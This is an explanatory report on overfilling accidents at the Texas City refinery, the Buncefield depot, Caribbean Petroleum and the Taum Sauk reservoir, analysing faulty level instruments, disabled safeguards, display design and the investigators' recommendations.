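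When the pressure jumped in the last few minutes, the board operator noticed that the blowdown drum's high-level alarm had not sounded, and he kept treating the problem as trapped gas. The alarm's float had a hole in it. Technicians usually tested the alarm by pushing the float up with a rod, which checked the switch but not whether the float would rise in liquid. The CSB thought a working alarm might have given the crew time to warn people nearby, although it would not have stopped the release.

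The tower had a sight glass, a window in a side tube that shows the liquid directly, but dirt had made it unreadable for several years. A clean glass would probably have shown only that the liquid was above its top, which would have been enough to expose the transmitter's reading as false. Technicians also could not calibrate the transmitter properly without a readable glass.

A fifth device, a pressure control valve for venting gas during start-up, had failed to move when operators tried it on 26 February and again on 22 March. The CSB concluded that this fault did not directly contribute to the overfilling.

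The transmitter, the separate switch and the sight glass were nominally independent, and no single breakdown disabled all three, but they shared a maintenance system. BP's technicians described the unit's instruments as run-down. A 1993 hazard study listed the tower's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, and a separate safety review ruled out an overfill as a credible event because of the transmitter and its alarm. Yet the refinery left these instruments off its list of critical equipment, and the CSB found no record of work on the transmitter in the previous five years.

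### The calculation missing from the screen

The flow meters could have revealed the overfilling without any level gauge. At 10:10 a.m. the tower was receiving 20,000 barrels a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour. One foot of the tower holds about 910 gallons, so with nothing leaving, the level should have risen about 38 feet an hour. At that rate, it would have gone from 13 feet at 9:51 to about 67 feet at 11:16, which matches CSB's figure.

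The outflow meter was also faulty, and showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving through a closed valve. Even an operator who believed that reading would have calculated that the level was rising 30 feet an hour. The error in the starting level, which the screen showed as just under 9 feet, would have made little difference after the first few minutes.

The control system did not calculate the material balance. It also showed the flow into the unit on one screen and the flow out on another, so the operator could not see the imbalance at a glance. The start-up procedure did not require him to calculate the balance or explain how, and his training had not covered the dangers of overfilling a tower.

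The CSB counted the display among the underlying causes. Showing the flows into and out of the tower side by side might not have been enough, because the operator already knew the outlet valve was shut but had no figure for how much liquid had built up. A screen that showed a calculated level of 67 feet next to a measured level of 8.65 feet would have been much harder to dismiss.

The industry already knew about this weakness. In July 1994, an upset at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, left a tower filling for several hours with its outlet shut. The screens showed the plant in separate pieces and gave no material balance. After the explosion and fire that followed, HSE recommended that control systems include an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a summary of the material balance. It addressed its lessons to the British refining industry, which included BP.

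### Why the refinery started the tower with known faults

Operators had reported problems with the transmitter and the sight glass before the start-up. Neither could be repaired while the unit was running, because the valves that isolated them from the tower leaked. Workers replaced those valves during the shutdown, but supervisors then decided that the schedule left too little time to fix the transmitter and planned to do it after the start-up.

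On 22 March, instrument technicians began checking the critical alarms. A supervisor told them to stop because the unit was about to start, then initialled the procedure to show that the checks were complete. BP also had a formal safety review for such start-ups, in which senior managers had to sign off on the condition of instruments and confirm that non-essential people had left the area. Nobody carried it out, because the responsible coordinator did not realise that it applied. In its preliminary findings, the CSB said that the refinery should not have started the tower with a faulty level indicator, alarm and control valve.

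Past experience had probably made this seem less reckless than it was. In 15 of the 19 start-ups the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range, and in eight it had stayed there for more than an hour. Pressure had passed its alarm limit in 14. Operators had good reason to avoid a low level, which could wreck the furnace, but they had never learned to fear a high one. The control system stored all these data, but BP did not treat any of the earlier start-ups as abnormal or investigate them. A program meant to report such excursions to managers had no upper limit for the tower's level, and no one had ever switched on its reporting function.

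Other towers had similar problems. CSB cites a review of 900 tower malfunctions by the distillation specialist Henry Kister. More of the problems began at the base than in any other section, and half of those at the base involved a high liquid level. Kister concluded that faulty level measurement and control were the main causes of high-level events. The review can't show how often towers overfill, because it leaves out start-ups that went well, but it does show that a refinery planning for tower failures in 2005 had reason to make overfilling a high priority.

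In February 1994, another tower in the same Texas City unit had overfilled while its level reading stayed at 91%, and the relief valves had released a large amount of vapour that did not ignite. In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during a start-up. Its outlet valve was closed, and its newly installed level transmitter had failed.

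### The disagreement between BP and the board

BP published its own investigation in 2005. According to the CSB, BP emphasised that the explosion would not have happened if the workers had followed the procedures.

The case for that claim is strong. The procedure called for the outlet valve to be in automatic, with a setpoint of 50%. The transmitter's reading was wrong but never fell below 78%, so the controller would have kept signaling the valve to open and drain the tower. The false reading misled the operator, but it would probably not have made the control loop respond wrongly. He had taken the loop out of service, so control of the tower depended on his understanding of the level.

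The CSB accepted that the crew had made errors and called these immediate causes of the accident. It objected that BP had not explained why experienced people ignored the procedure. Managers had certified the procedure as up to date every year, although it gave no way to handle the level swings that occurred in nearly every start-up. They allowed operators to mark steps "not applicable" without a safety review, and had let crews run the valve by hand for years. The procedure also had no instructions for stopping halfway and handing over to another shift, as happened that night. Telling operators to obey it would not have prevented the level swings or removed their fear of damaging the furnace.

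The two positions agree on what happened and differ mainly over what needed fixing. In a March 2007 statement, CSB blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation". The root causes in its report include weak oversight by BP's board of directors, a failure to provide enough resources to prevent major accidents, and a reliance on injury rates that revealed little about the risk of explosions. CSB ranked the poor maintenance programme below these, as a contributing cause, because it saw the broken instruments as a symptom of how the company spent its money. The ranking does not mean that the accident would have happened with working instruments.

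### Recommendations on displays and overfill protection

The tower had no trip to shut off the feed or the furnace at a high level, so even with perfect instruments it relied on a person to stop an overfill. HSE had recommended such an automatic device after Milford Haven, and American instrument engineers had suggested one in 1985. According to CSB's report, protection should work independently of the normal controls where an overfill could be severe. At Texas City a trip would also have required a change in working habits. Crews ran the tower above its high-level alarm in most start-ups, so a trip set near that point would have kept interrupting them, and they would have been tempted to bypass it.

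CSB made two recommendations to the refinery on these subjects. The first was to give distillation towers multiple level indicators and suitable automatic controls against overfilling, and to set up its screens to show the material balance clearly. The second was to keep a proper history of instrument tests and repairs, and to require faulty equipment to be repaired before a start-up. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a digest published in March 2025, lists both as closed with acceptable action.

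Those two recommendations applied to a single refinery. For the wider industry, CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute, which writes many of the industry's standards, to treat vessel overfilling as a hazard in its guide to designing relief systems. The institute did so in its 2014 edition. CSB's other requests to industry bodies covered matters such as trailers, fatigue, safety statistics and managing organisational change. None called for material-balance displays at other companies' plants.

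By 2025, the CSB had closed 25 of the 26 recommendations from its investigation. The one still open is for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to require a safety review before a company makes organisational changes such as mergers, staff reductions or budget cuts. The CSB lists the agency's response as unacceptable.

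## Buncefield, 2005: a stuck tank gauge and a disabled high-level switch

Less than nine months after the Texas City explosion, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London. The petrol formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 6 a.m. on Sunday 11 December 2005. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one. The industrial estate next door, which would have been busy on a weekday, was quiet. Fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. People heard the blast as far away as the Netherlands, according to the Environment Agency's *Buncefield* (2025).

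Unlike the tower at Texas City, the tank at Buncefield had an automatic device to stop an overfill. This was a high-level switch, separate from the level gauge, that should have closed the valves on the incoming pipeline. The gauge stuck, and the switch could not work because its test lever was in the wrong position.

HSE and the Environment Agency investigated the accident together as the COMAH Competent Authority, the joint authority for sites with major accident hazards. Their account of the causes, *Buncefield*, came out in 2011, after the criminal trials had ended. Wayne Vernon, an HSE inspector, later found that 62 HSE inspectors had spent almost 30,000 working days on the case. He describes the work in the Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Buncefield* (2025), an anniversary issue of a process safety journal.

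### A depot with little control over its deliveries

Tank 912 belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture between Total and Chevron. Total's employees ran the site. Three pipelines brought fuel to the site from refineries. The control room supervisors operated one of them, the Finaline, while staff elsewhere controlled the other two, the UKOP lines. The supervisors could not see on their screens whether a UKOP line was running or how fast the fuel was flowing.

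They also had no direct way to stop the flow. In an emergency, they had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring company's site. Otherwise, the flow would stop only if a tank's high-level switch operated. The tank screens showed a red "stop" button that was supposed to close all the valves beside the tanks. Several supervisors did not know that this function had never existed.

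On the evening of 10 December, petrol began to flow into Tank 912 from one of the UKOP lines.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:50 p.m. | Filling starts. The tank can hold 6,000 cubic metres |
| 3:05 a.m. | The level on the screen stops rising, but petrol keeps flowing in |
| By 5:37 a.m. | The tank is full, and petrol spills from vents in its roof |
| Soon afterwards | Security cameras record white vapour around the tank |
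| 6:01 a.m. | Someone presses the fire alarm button, and the cloud explodes almost immediately |

The depot had no equipment to detect a leak. People outside the site and tanker drivers waiting to load noticed the vapour cloud and warned the staff. Pressing the fire alarm also started the firefighting water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour.

### The petrol that the gauge missed

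The pipeline was delivering about 550 cubic metres an hour, so between 3:05 and 5:37 the tank received about 1,390 cubic metres (550 × 2.53) that did not appear on the screen, nearly a quarter of its capacity. An earlier estimate was that the gauge stuck at about 3:00 and the tank overflowed at about 5:20, which gives roughly 1,280 cubic metres. Both figures assume that nobody was drawing petrol off at the same time.

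Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour, and no one told the supervisors. In the 24 minutes between 5:37 and 6:01, a steady flow of 550 cubic metres an hour would have spilled 220 cubic metres of petrol, and a steady 900 would have spilled 360. The COMAH Competent Authority puts the spill at more than 250 cubic metres, which fits an increase partway through.

The supervisors at Buncefield had no flow reading for this pipeline, whereas the control system at Texas City had the flow readings needed for a material balance but displayed them on separate screens. The Buncefield supervisors could in theory work out the flow from how fast the tank was filling, but that meant relying on the gauge they needed to check. With the gauge stuck, the calculation would have given a flow of zero, as if the delivery had stopped. The calculation was hard even when the gauge worked,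 because several tanks could be filling at once and a tank could be supplying road tankers while it filled.

### Three alarms from one gauge

The gauge was a servo gauge, in which a small motor raises or lowers a weight on a wire to keep the weight at the surface of the liquid. The length of wire let out gives the level. The mechanism relies on gears, bearings and a drum that must wind the wire evenly. If one of these jams, the weight stops following the surface and the reading freezes at a believable value.

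This gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August 2005, when the tank came back into service after maintenance. Supervisors often freed it by raising the weight to the top and letting it settle again, which they called "stowing". At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Its engineers found stiff gears and noted that some bearings needed changing, but nobody changed them. The gauge was usually working again by the time the engineers left, and they never established why it stuck.

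The gauge failed fourteen times in 102 days, or once every 175 hours. The longest interval between dangerous failures that HSE accepts for an ordinary control system is 100,000 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stuck reading is dangerous only if the tank is filling and nobody notices. Still, it shows how much the site relied on the high-level switch.

The tank had three high-level alarms below the level of that switch. The supervisor could set the level of the first, and the other two, called "high" and "high-high", were fixed at higher levels. Having three helps if a supervisor is busy and misses the first, or needs time to find another tank. But all three used the gauge's reading, and the gauge stuck below the lowest setting, so none could sound.

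The eight supervisors relied on these alarms to control filling, but each used them differently. They sometimes let the level rise past "high" or even "high-high" because storage space was short, and the written procedures gave no guidance on when this was acceptable. The gauging system also had only one screen, which could show only one tank fully at a time. On the night of the accident, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack, behind those for four other tanks.

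The supervisors' fault is less clear than that of the operator at Texas City, who had deliberately shut an outlet valve. In a later commercial case, the judge, Mr Justice David Steel, thought it legitimate to suggest that no one had been monitoring the screens and the supervisors were simply waiting for the alarms. The COMAH Competent Authority found signs that they were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank, and blamed a poor shift handover and the overlapping windows. Both accounts may be true, because a supervisor who thought the delivery was going elsewhere would have had no reason to bring Tank 912's window to the front and would have expected an alarm if he was wrong.

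Software could have detected the frozen reading. Supervisors could enter whether a tank was meant to be filling or emptying, and the gauging system could raise an alarm if the level did not change accordingly. Nobody had set this function up correctly for Tank 912 that night, and the supervisors did not normally use it as intended. Later versions of the system could also compare the level with delivery data. With that comparison, an alarm set to sound at a difference of 100 cubic metres would have gone off about 11 minutes after the gauge stuck, more than two hours before the tank overflowed.

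The simpler function had an advantage at this site because it needed no flow reading from the pipeline. It would probably have produced some false alarms, since a tank's level stays steady when the tank is filling and supplying tankers at the same rate.

### A switch that its own test could disable

The high-level switch sat on the tank's roof. A weight hung from it on a wire inside the tank, above a floating deck that rested on the petrol to limit evaporation. If the petrol rose too far, the deck would lift the weight, which would raise a magnet inside the switch. The magnet would operate a pair of electrical contacts, which would sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

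The switch's manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had added a lever so that technicians could test the switch without filling the tank. TAV sold the same basic design for detecting low levels, so the lever moved both ways.

| Position of the lever | Purpose | Effect on Tank 912 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Normal operation | The deck can raise the magnet and stop the filling |
| Up | Testing a high-level switch | The magnet rises and the alarm sounds, although the tank is not full |
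| Down | Testing a low-level switch | The magnet cannot rise far enough, so the switch is disabled |

To test the switch, a technician removed a padlock, raised the lever, checked that the alarm sounded, returned the lever to horizontal and replaced the padlock. The switch on Tank 912 had no padlock, so the lever could drop to the lower position under its own weight and that of the mechanism, or a technician could leave it there.

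On an older version of the switch, a notch held the lever in place, so the padlock was only an extra precaution. TAV redesigned the mechanism in the 1990s to use fewer parts. The new lever had no notch, so only the padlock held it horizontal.

A change in the electrical contacts made the fault harder to notice. In the arrangement that TAV intended for alarms, the magnet normally sat beside the contacts and moved away when the level was wrong. Moving the lever in either direction would have set off the alarm, so a fallen lever would have been noticed. In the switch that Motherwell ordered for Tank 912, the magnet normally sat below the contacts and had to rise to reach them, so a fallen lever produced no signal.

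Testing the switch could disable it even if it passed, because the technician had to move the lever to do the test. This differs from the incomplete proof tests described earlier, which miss certain faults. The usual formula for a safeguard's chance of failing on demand assumes that the safeguard works after each test. If the lever drops as soon as the technician leaves, the switch is disabled until the next test, and testing it more often does not help.

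### What the companies did not tell each other

TAV knew that customers used its switches on hazardous sites, but it had not properly reviewed the effects of the new design. It told users to relock the lever without explaining that the switch might not work otherwise, and in its documents it described the padlock as a security measure. It also did not ask Motherwell what the switch was for, although a model for high levels only would not have needed the lower position.

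Motherwell's staff were experienced, but they apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. They did not ask TAV for the technical data, so they had none to give to HOSL. No one at the site understood the switch. The site's safety report required a formal review whenever someone replaced critical equipment. Nobody carried one out when the new switch was installed on 1 July 2004, even though it looked different from the old one and had a different test mechanism.

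HOSL was also used to running tanks without this protection. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank for the three months until the replacement arrived. The busy tank next to it had been without a working switch for at least nine months.

Vernon inspected another of the company's switches on a tank that had survived the fire, and it had no padlock either. Every switch on a different company's tanks, on the other side of a chain-link fence, had one. He regards this as a striking demonstration of the value of safety culture, but it may be weaker evidence than he suggests, because the neighbours could have fitted their padlocks to prevent tampering without knowing what else the padlocks did. Many other users of the switch also left them off until the warnings that followed the accident. In July 2006, HSE issued a safety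 alert to sites that relied on such switches. TAV then added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal.

### Why the faults lasted

The site's throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, partly because a neighbouring Shell terminal closed in 2002 and HOSL took over its business. The tanks had little spare room, and supervisors had to divert deliveries between them to avoid overfilling. They also believed they had to give the UKOP lines priority, because the company might face a penalty for slowing or stopping one.

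The supervisors worked 12-hour shifts with no fixed breaks, and overtime sometimes took them to 84 hours in a week. They resisted the hiring of another supervisor because they would have lost overtime pay. They tried to allow 15 minutes for the handover at the end of a shift, but the company did not pay them for that time. The handover form had space only for information about the Finaline.

Few of the gauge's faults came to the attention of anyone who could have dealt with the cause. The site had an electronic defect log, but supervisors tended not to use it if stowing the gauge or a quick visit from Motherwell had cleared the problem. The log included none of the 14 times the gauge stuck, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. Motherwell also had no effective way to spot repeated faults on one instrument.

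One supervisor asked for a second high-level switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. Others used a small alarm clock, partly to remind themselves when a tank should be nearly full. This was a crude material balance that did not depend on the gauge. In the Loss Prevention Bulletin, Fiona Macleod, who chairs the journal's editorial panel, describes the clock as "a cry for help". The method worked better for the Finaline, where the supervisors knew the flow, than for the UKOP lines, where the flow could change without their knowledge.

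HOSL had no employees, and its board of directors met twice a year. Auditors had checked that the site had written safety procedures, but not whether the procedures worked or whether people followed them.

Five companies were convicted in 2010: Total, HOSL, TAV, Motherwell and British Pipeline Agency, which ran the neighbouring site. Total and HOSL were each fined more than £1 million, while TAV and Motherwell, which had contested the charges, were fined £1,000 each. HSE's *Buncefield response* puts the five companies' combined fines and costs at almost £10 million. The judge, Mr Justice Calvert-Smith, said that cost-cutting had not been a major part of the prosecution's case, and he attributed the failings more to inefficiency and complacency about safety. During the investigation, however, site operators had told Vernon about constant cuts that had left fewer and fewer of them on the site.

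### Automatic protection, and ways to test it

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, the independent body that supervised the investigation, made 25 recommendations for the whole industry in *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007). The main one on instruments was that large petrol depots should fit automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. A joint task group of regulators and industry had already called for better overfill protection but had not required it to be automatic.

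The board argued that separate safeguards can fail from a common cause. Suppose a depot has a gauge and a completely separate high-level alarm, but both rely on the same supervisor to act. An emergency elsewhere could distract that supervisor from the gauge and then from the alarm, so the two instruments don't provide independent protection. A system that closes the valve automatically removes this weakness.

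Tank 912 already had an automatic switch that was separate from the gauge, so this recommendation alone would not have prevented the accident. The board's advice on testing and design came closer to the actual fault. It objected to simple switches inside a tank because the only complete test is to raise the liquid to the danger level, which risks an overfill and which sites are reluctant to do. It suggested two alternatives:

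- **Sensors that check themselves.** These report most faults as they happen.
- **A small chamber outside the tank.** A pipe would connect it to the main tank at the danger level, so that petrol would run into it only if the tank was too full. Technicians could fill the chamber to test the sensor without overfilling the tank.

The board also wanted gauging systems to compare tank levels with pipeline flows and planned deliveries. It wanted the depot receiving the fuel to have final control over filling, so that it could stop a delivery without depending on a phone call or on someone at another site.

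Germany's Commission for Plant Safety, which advises the federal government, went further on hardware in its own review, finished in 2009. It asked for overfill protection that either has backup devices or monitors itself, and for operators to stop filling if a level gauge fails. Mark Hailwood, of a German state environment agency, writes in the Loss Prevention Bulletin that these criteria effectively rule out mechanical devices like the one at Buncefield.

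### Caribbean Petroleum, 2009: hourly readings and no backup

On 23 October 2009, nearly four years after Buncefield, vapour from another overflowing petrol tank exploded at the Caribbean Petroleum depot in Bayamón, Puerto Rico. The vapour cloud covered 107 acres (43 hectares). The explosion damaged about 300 homes and businesses, and 17 of the depot's 48 tanks burned. Three people at a nearby military base suffered minor injuries. The main account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015).

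A ship was unloading more than 11.5 million gallons of petrol, and the only tank big enough for all of it already had fuel in it, so the operators had to switch the flow between several smaller tanks. Each tank had a float on a metal tape, connected to a dial on the tank's side. A transmitter was supposed to send the reading to a computer, which would show the level and calculate the filling rate. Lightning often damaged the transmitters, and repairs took weeks. The one on Tank 409 had been out of service for about a week, and maintenance staff were waiting for parts.

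An operator therefore walked to the tank every hour, read the dial and reported the level to the supervisor, who calculated by hand when the tank would be full. At both 10 p.m. and 11 p.m. on 22 October, the supervisor calculated that it would be full at 1 a.m., but it began to overflow at about 11:57 p.m. On his midnight round, the operator smelled petrol and saw a white fog before he reached the tank. The cloud ignited at 12:23 a.m.

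The board calculated the time of the overflow with a material balance. The ship had pumped out 261,878 barrels, but the tanks accounted for 257,260. The missing 4,618 barrels, or about 730 cubic metres, would have taken 26 minutes to escape at the estimated flow of 10,500 barrels an hour.

At the same flow, the two hours of filling in the 11 p.m. estimate would have required about 21,000 barrels of free space, but the tank overflowed after receiving about 10,000. If the supervisor had the flow right, the dial was understating the tank's contents by about 11,000 barrels, or 9% of its capacity. The dial could have been moving but reading too low, or the flow could have increased after 11 p.m. A stuck dial is not the most likely explanation, because the second estimate would then have moved to 2 a.m.

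The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed a faulty gauge, changes in the flow from the ship and a failure of the tank's floating roof as possible causes, but could not determine which was responsible. The explosion had destroyed the roof, and the depot had no way to see changes in the ship's pumping rate as they happened.

| | Buncefield, Tank 912 | Caribbean Petroleum, Tank 409 |
|---|---|---|
| Level on the control-room screen | Stuck | Missing, because the transmitter was out of service |
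| How staff followed the filling | Relied mainly on alarms | Read a dial every hour and calculated the time left |
| Independent high-level alarm | Fitted but disabled | None |
| Automatic shut-off | Fitted but disabled | None |
| Time from overflow to explosion | About 24 minutes | About 26 minutes |
| Petrol spilled | More than 250 cubic metres | About 730 cubic metres |

The operators in Puerto Rico were more active than the supervisors at Buncefield seem to have been, but their checks all used one float-and-tape gauge, and an hour between readings was long enough for the tank to fill and overflow. They also worked under commercial pressure, because the depot had to pay extra if unloading took longer than agreed.

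In the United States, the fire code for flammable liquids required only one layer of protection, which could be regular gauging, and the main industry standard required automatic protection only at remotely operated depots. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency to require automatic overfill protection at petroleum storage sites, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *CSB issues final report on Caribbean Petroleum explosion, makes recommendations*.

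### How often tanks overflow

Data from one American operator suggest that a tank overflows once in every 3,300 fillings. At that rate, a depot that fills ten tanks a week would have an overflow about every six years. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board cited the figure as evidence that overflows are not rare. The figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a single company and does not distinguish a few litres on the roof from a major spill.

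Most spills do not ignite. The board listed eight from fuel and chemical tanks between 1993 and 2005, and only one, in Jacksonville, Florida, led to an explosion. In 2004 a tank in Casper, Wyoming, released up to 1,270 cubic metres of petrol, about five times as much as at Buncefield, but the petrol stayed inside the wall around the tank and did not ignite. Caribbean Petroleum had recorded eight overfills between 1992 and 1999. After several spills without a fire, a company can come to think of an overflow as a cleanup job.

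Calculated frequencies are not much more reliable. Ken Patterson, a process safety specialist, recalls in the Loss Prevention Bulletin that a review after Buncefield found teams got sharply different results when they multiplied failure probabilities to estimate the risk of an overfill. HOSL's assessment had counted the gauge as a protective system, although the gauge was part of the ordinary controls and its failure was one of the faults the site needed protection against.

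The regulators' twenty-year reviews are positive about the changes since the accident. In HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on*, its chief executive, Sarah Albon, says the legacy of the investigations and new standards still protects people. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years on* (2025) also points to the new standards for fuel storage. Macleod is more cautious and asks whether the industry is really safer or "just more comfortable". The rate of one in 3,300 can't be used to answer her question because it dates from before the reforms. In 2015, the US Chemical Safety Board found no complete national record of fuel depot incidents from which to calculate a newer rate.

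## Taum Sauk, 2005: an automatic pumping scheme that overfilled a reservoir

On 14 December 2005, a mountaintop reservoir in Missouri overflowed because a pump kept running after the reservoir was full. The spilling water broke through the dam at about 5:15 a.m., and about 1.4 billion gallons (5.3 million cubic metres) ran down the mountain in roughly 25 minutes. The flood injured a family of five but killed no one.

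The reservoir belonged to the Taum Sauk power station, which the electricity company AmerenUE operated remotely. The reservoir's level sensors had come loose and were reading about four feet too low. Two backup probes should have stopped the pump, but they hung higher than the lowest part of the wall.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydroelectric plants in the United States, sent a team to investigate. Its *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) is the most detailed account of the controls. FERC had reviewed the plans for recent work on the reservoir, so it was partly investigating a project it had overseen. It also appointed a panel of three outside engineers, Hendron, Ehasz and Paul. In *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006), they agree with FERC's team about the instruments but put more weight on the reservoir's design.

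### Storing electricity as water on a hilltop

A pumped-storage station stores energy by moving water uphill. At night, when electricity is plentiful, pumps lift water from a lower reservoir to an upper one. When demand rises the next day, the water runs back down and drives the pumps in reverse, as generators. Taum Sauk had two of these pump-generators, with a combined output of 450 megawatts, and its upper reservoir was about 800 feet (240 metres) above the lower one.

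The upper reservoir covered 55 acres on the levelled top of Proffit Mountain. A ring of piled rock more than a mile long, topped by a 10-foot concrete wall, held the water in. Other dams of this type had such walls to stop waves, but Taum Sauk stored water against its wall every day. The rock had settled unevenly by one to two feet since the 1960s, so the top of the wall was no longer level. Its lowest point was 1,597.0 feet above sea level.

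No river fed the reservoir, so it could overfill only through pumping or heavy rain. The designers therefore left out a spillway, a channel that lets excess water escape safely, and relied on the controls to stop the pumps. A programmable controller stopped the first pump at one level and the second at a slightly higher one. Operators at Osage, another AmerenUE power station, could also start and stop the pumps remotely, on instructions from a control centre in St. Louis.

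The normal fill level was 1,596 feet, a foot below the lowest point of the wall. Until 2004 the margin had been about two feet, because the staff checked the level against a gauge fixed to the wall, which had sunk a foot and taken the gauge with it. AmerenUE then replaced the gauge with accurate markings but kept the 1,596-foot fill level, so the water rose a foot higher than before.

### Sensors that moved

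The company fitted the new markings while it was lining the reservoir with plastic to stop leaks. It replaced all the level instruments at the same time. Three pressure sensors now sat in a plastic pipe that ran down the inside slope, at an elevation of 1,500 feet. The controller converted the pressure into a depth of water and added it to the sensors' elevation:

water level = elevation of the sensors + depth of water above them

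The calculation is correct only if the sensors stay in place. AmerenUE did not want bolt holes in the new liner, so the installers tied the pipes to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope. The fastenings failed, probably under the force of water the pumps discharged from a shaft about 125 feet away, and the pipes bowed sideways. Because the pipes were fixed at their upper ends, the bowing pulled their lower ends and the sensors up the slope.

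FERC calculated that a sideways bow of about 17 feet would lift the sensors by 4 feet. The morning's readings fit a 4-foot lift. The true water level peaked at about 1,597.7 feet. Sensors at 1,504 feet would have had 93.7 feet of water above them, and a controller still set for sensors at 1,500 feet would have shown a level of 1,593.7 feet, as the operators' screens did.

Part of the error could in principle have come from the software. Paul C. Rizzo Associates' *Forensic Investigation and Root Cause Analysis*, which AmerenUE commissioned, describes tests showing that the two sensors still in use read about 8 feet and 1 foot too high. The controller subtracted 9.4 feet from the first reading and 2.4 feet from the second, which would have made the level read about 1.5 feet too low if the sensors had been at their intended elevation. Hendron and colleagues found no stated basis for these subtractions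 but thought someone might have chosen them to match the true level. The level readings agreed closely with a separate gauge in early 2005, which suggests that the subtractions were about right at first and that the sensors moved later.

### Two corrections for a changing error

On 25 September 2005, winds from the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the reservoir wall. A worker compared the sight to Niagara Falls. The staff ran the generators to lower the water and later repaired the erosion with 79 tons of gravel.

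Two days later the plant superintendent, Richard Cooper, saw damp patches on the wall on a calm morning. The display showed the normal 1,596 feet, but he climbed onto his vehicle to look over the wall and saw that the water was within four inches of the top. One of the three sensors differed from the other two by about a foot, so a colleague removed it from the average. The colleague then programmed the controller to add 0.4 feet to the result, which made the display match what they had seen.

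That correction was valid only if the error stayed constant. In early October an inspection showed that the pipes had come loose and were bending, and the staff understood that this would make the sensors read low. On 7 October they lowered the cut-off for the last pump from 1,596 to 1,594 feet. With the new setting, the pumps would overfill the reservoir only if the sensors read more than 3 feet low.

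This was a sensible stopgap, but nobody established how far the pipes might still move. The staff checked the level by eye only once a week. A diver advised that the pipes could be straightened once the company had made a new fastening system. The parts had arrived by 23 November, but the company had trouble booking the diver and postponed the repair until the reservoir's scheduled drawdown in spring 2006. It did not tell FERC about the September overflow or the loose pipes.

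By the morning of 13 December, the error was at least as large as the allowance. A pressure gauge in the powerhouse indicated a water level 4.2 feet above the one on the display. Pumping happened to stop when the display showed 1,591.7 feet. If it had continued to the 1,594-foot cut-off, the true level would have reached about 1,598.2 feet and the reservoir would have overflowed a day earlier than it did.

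### Backup probes above the edge

The backup system used two metal probes that hung near the top of the wall and worked independently of the pressure sensors. Water touching a probe would complete an electrical circuit. In November 2004 the probes were at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, and either could stop the pumps.

The lower probe was therefore exactly at the normal fill level, where a small wave could set it off. It tripped a pump on 30 November 2004, two weeks after the reservoir returned to service. The next day a consulting engineer added a delay, so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds before it could trigger a trip. In February 2005 he changed the logic so that both probes had to be wet to trigger one. He later told investigators that he had probably done this to match the change he had made to the low-water probes, which had been causing false trips.

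Someone also raised the probes, though investigators could not establish exactly when or why. By 30 September 2005 they hung 7 and 4 inches below the top of the wall. The wall there was a foot higher than at its lowest point, so water could spill over the lowest section before reaching either probe. The tops of 33 of the wall's 60-foot panels were below the upper probe.

| | Feet above sea level | Compared with the lowest point of the wall |
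|---|---|---|
| Top of the wall beside the probes | 1,598.0 | 1.0 above |
| Highest true water level on 14 December (estimate) | 1,597.7 | 0.7 above |
| Upper backup probe | 1,597.7 | 0.7 above |
| Lower backup probe | 1,597.4 | 0.4 above |
| **Lowest point of the wall** | **1,597.0** | |
| Backup probes in November 2004 | 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 | 0.8 to 1.0 below |
| Normal fill level until October 2005 | 1,596.0 | 1.0 below |
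| Cut-off for the last pump from October 2005 | 1,594.0 on the display | 3.0 below |
| Displayed level when the last pump stopped | 1,593.7 | 3.3 below |

The company had the information to notice the mistake. Its field notes from November 2004 recorded the lowest point of the wall. On 7 October 2005 an employee emailed that the lower probe should have reacted on 27 September, when the water was four inches from the top. The probe was working, but the water was four inches from the top of a low panel, which put it about nine inches below the probe. The employee offered to lower the probes but added that their height was probably meant to prevent nuisance trips, and the probes stayed at the same height.

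Of the three changes, the probes' new height did the most harm. At their original positions, the probes would have stopped the pump about nine inches below the lowest point of the wall, even with the delay and the new logic. The 60-second delay did the least harm, because one pump could raise the water by only about three-quarters of an inch in that time. Requiring both probes was worse. If each probe fails independently once in 100 demands, requiring both instead of either one raises the system's failure rate from about once in 10,000 demands to about once in 50.

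With the probes at their final height, the original logic might still have saved the dam. The lower probe would have stopped the pump at around 1,597.4 or 1,597.5 feet. Water would already have been spilling over the lowest panel, but it would barely have reached the top of the section that later collapsed. This is uncertain because wind was making waves of up to half a foot, and the water only just reached the lower probe by one of the panel's estimates.

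Nuisance trips were a problem that the company could have prevented by lowering the fill level. Each foot of water at the top of the reservoir was only about 1.3% of its capacity. The pressure sensors alone could be wrong by more than half a foot even when properly mounted, so a one-foot margin left little room for waves or a backup trip.

Nobody had to review changes to the program. FERC found no formal procedure for testing or documenting them, and the person who made a change decided how much to test it. In September 2005, someone making a change left two letters out of a signal's name, and as a result one of the pumps would not have responded to the backup probes. The error made no difference on 14 December because that pump had stopped before the water reached the probes.

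### The last hour of pumping

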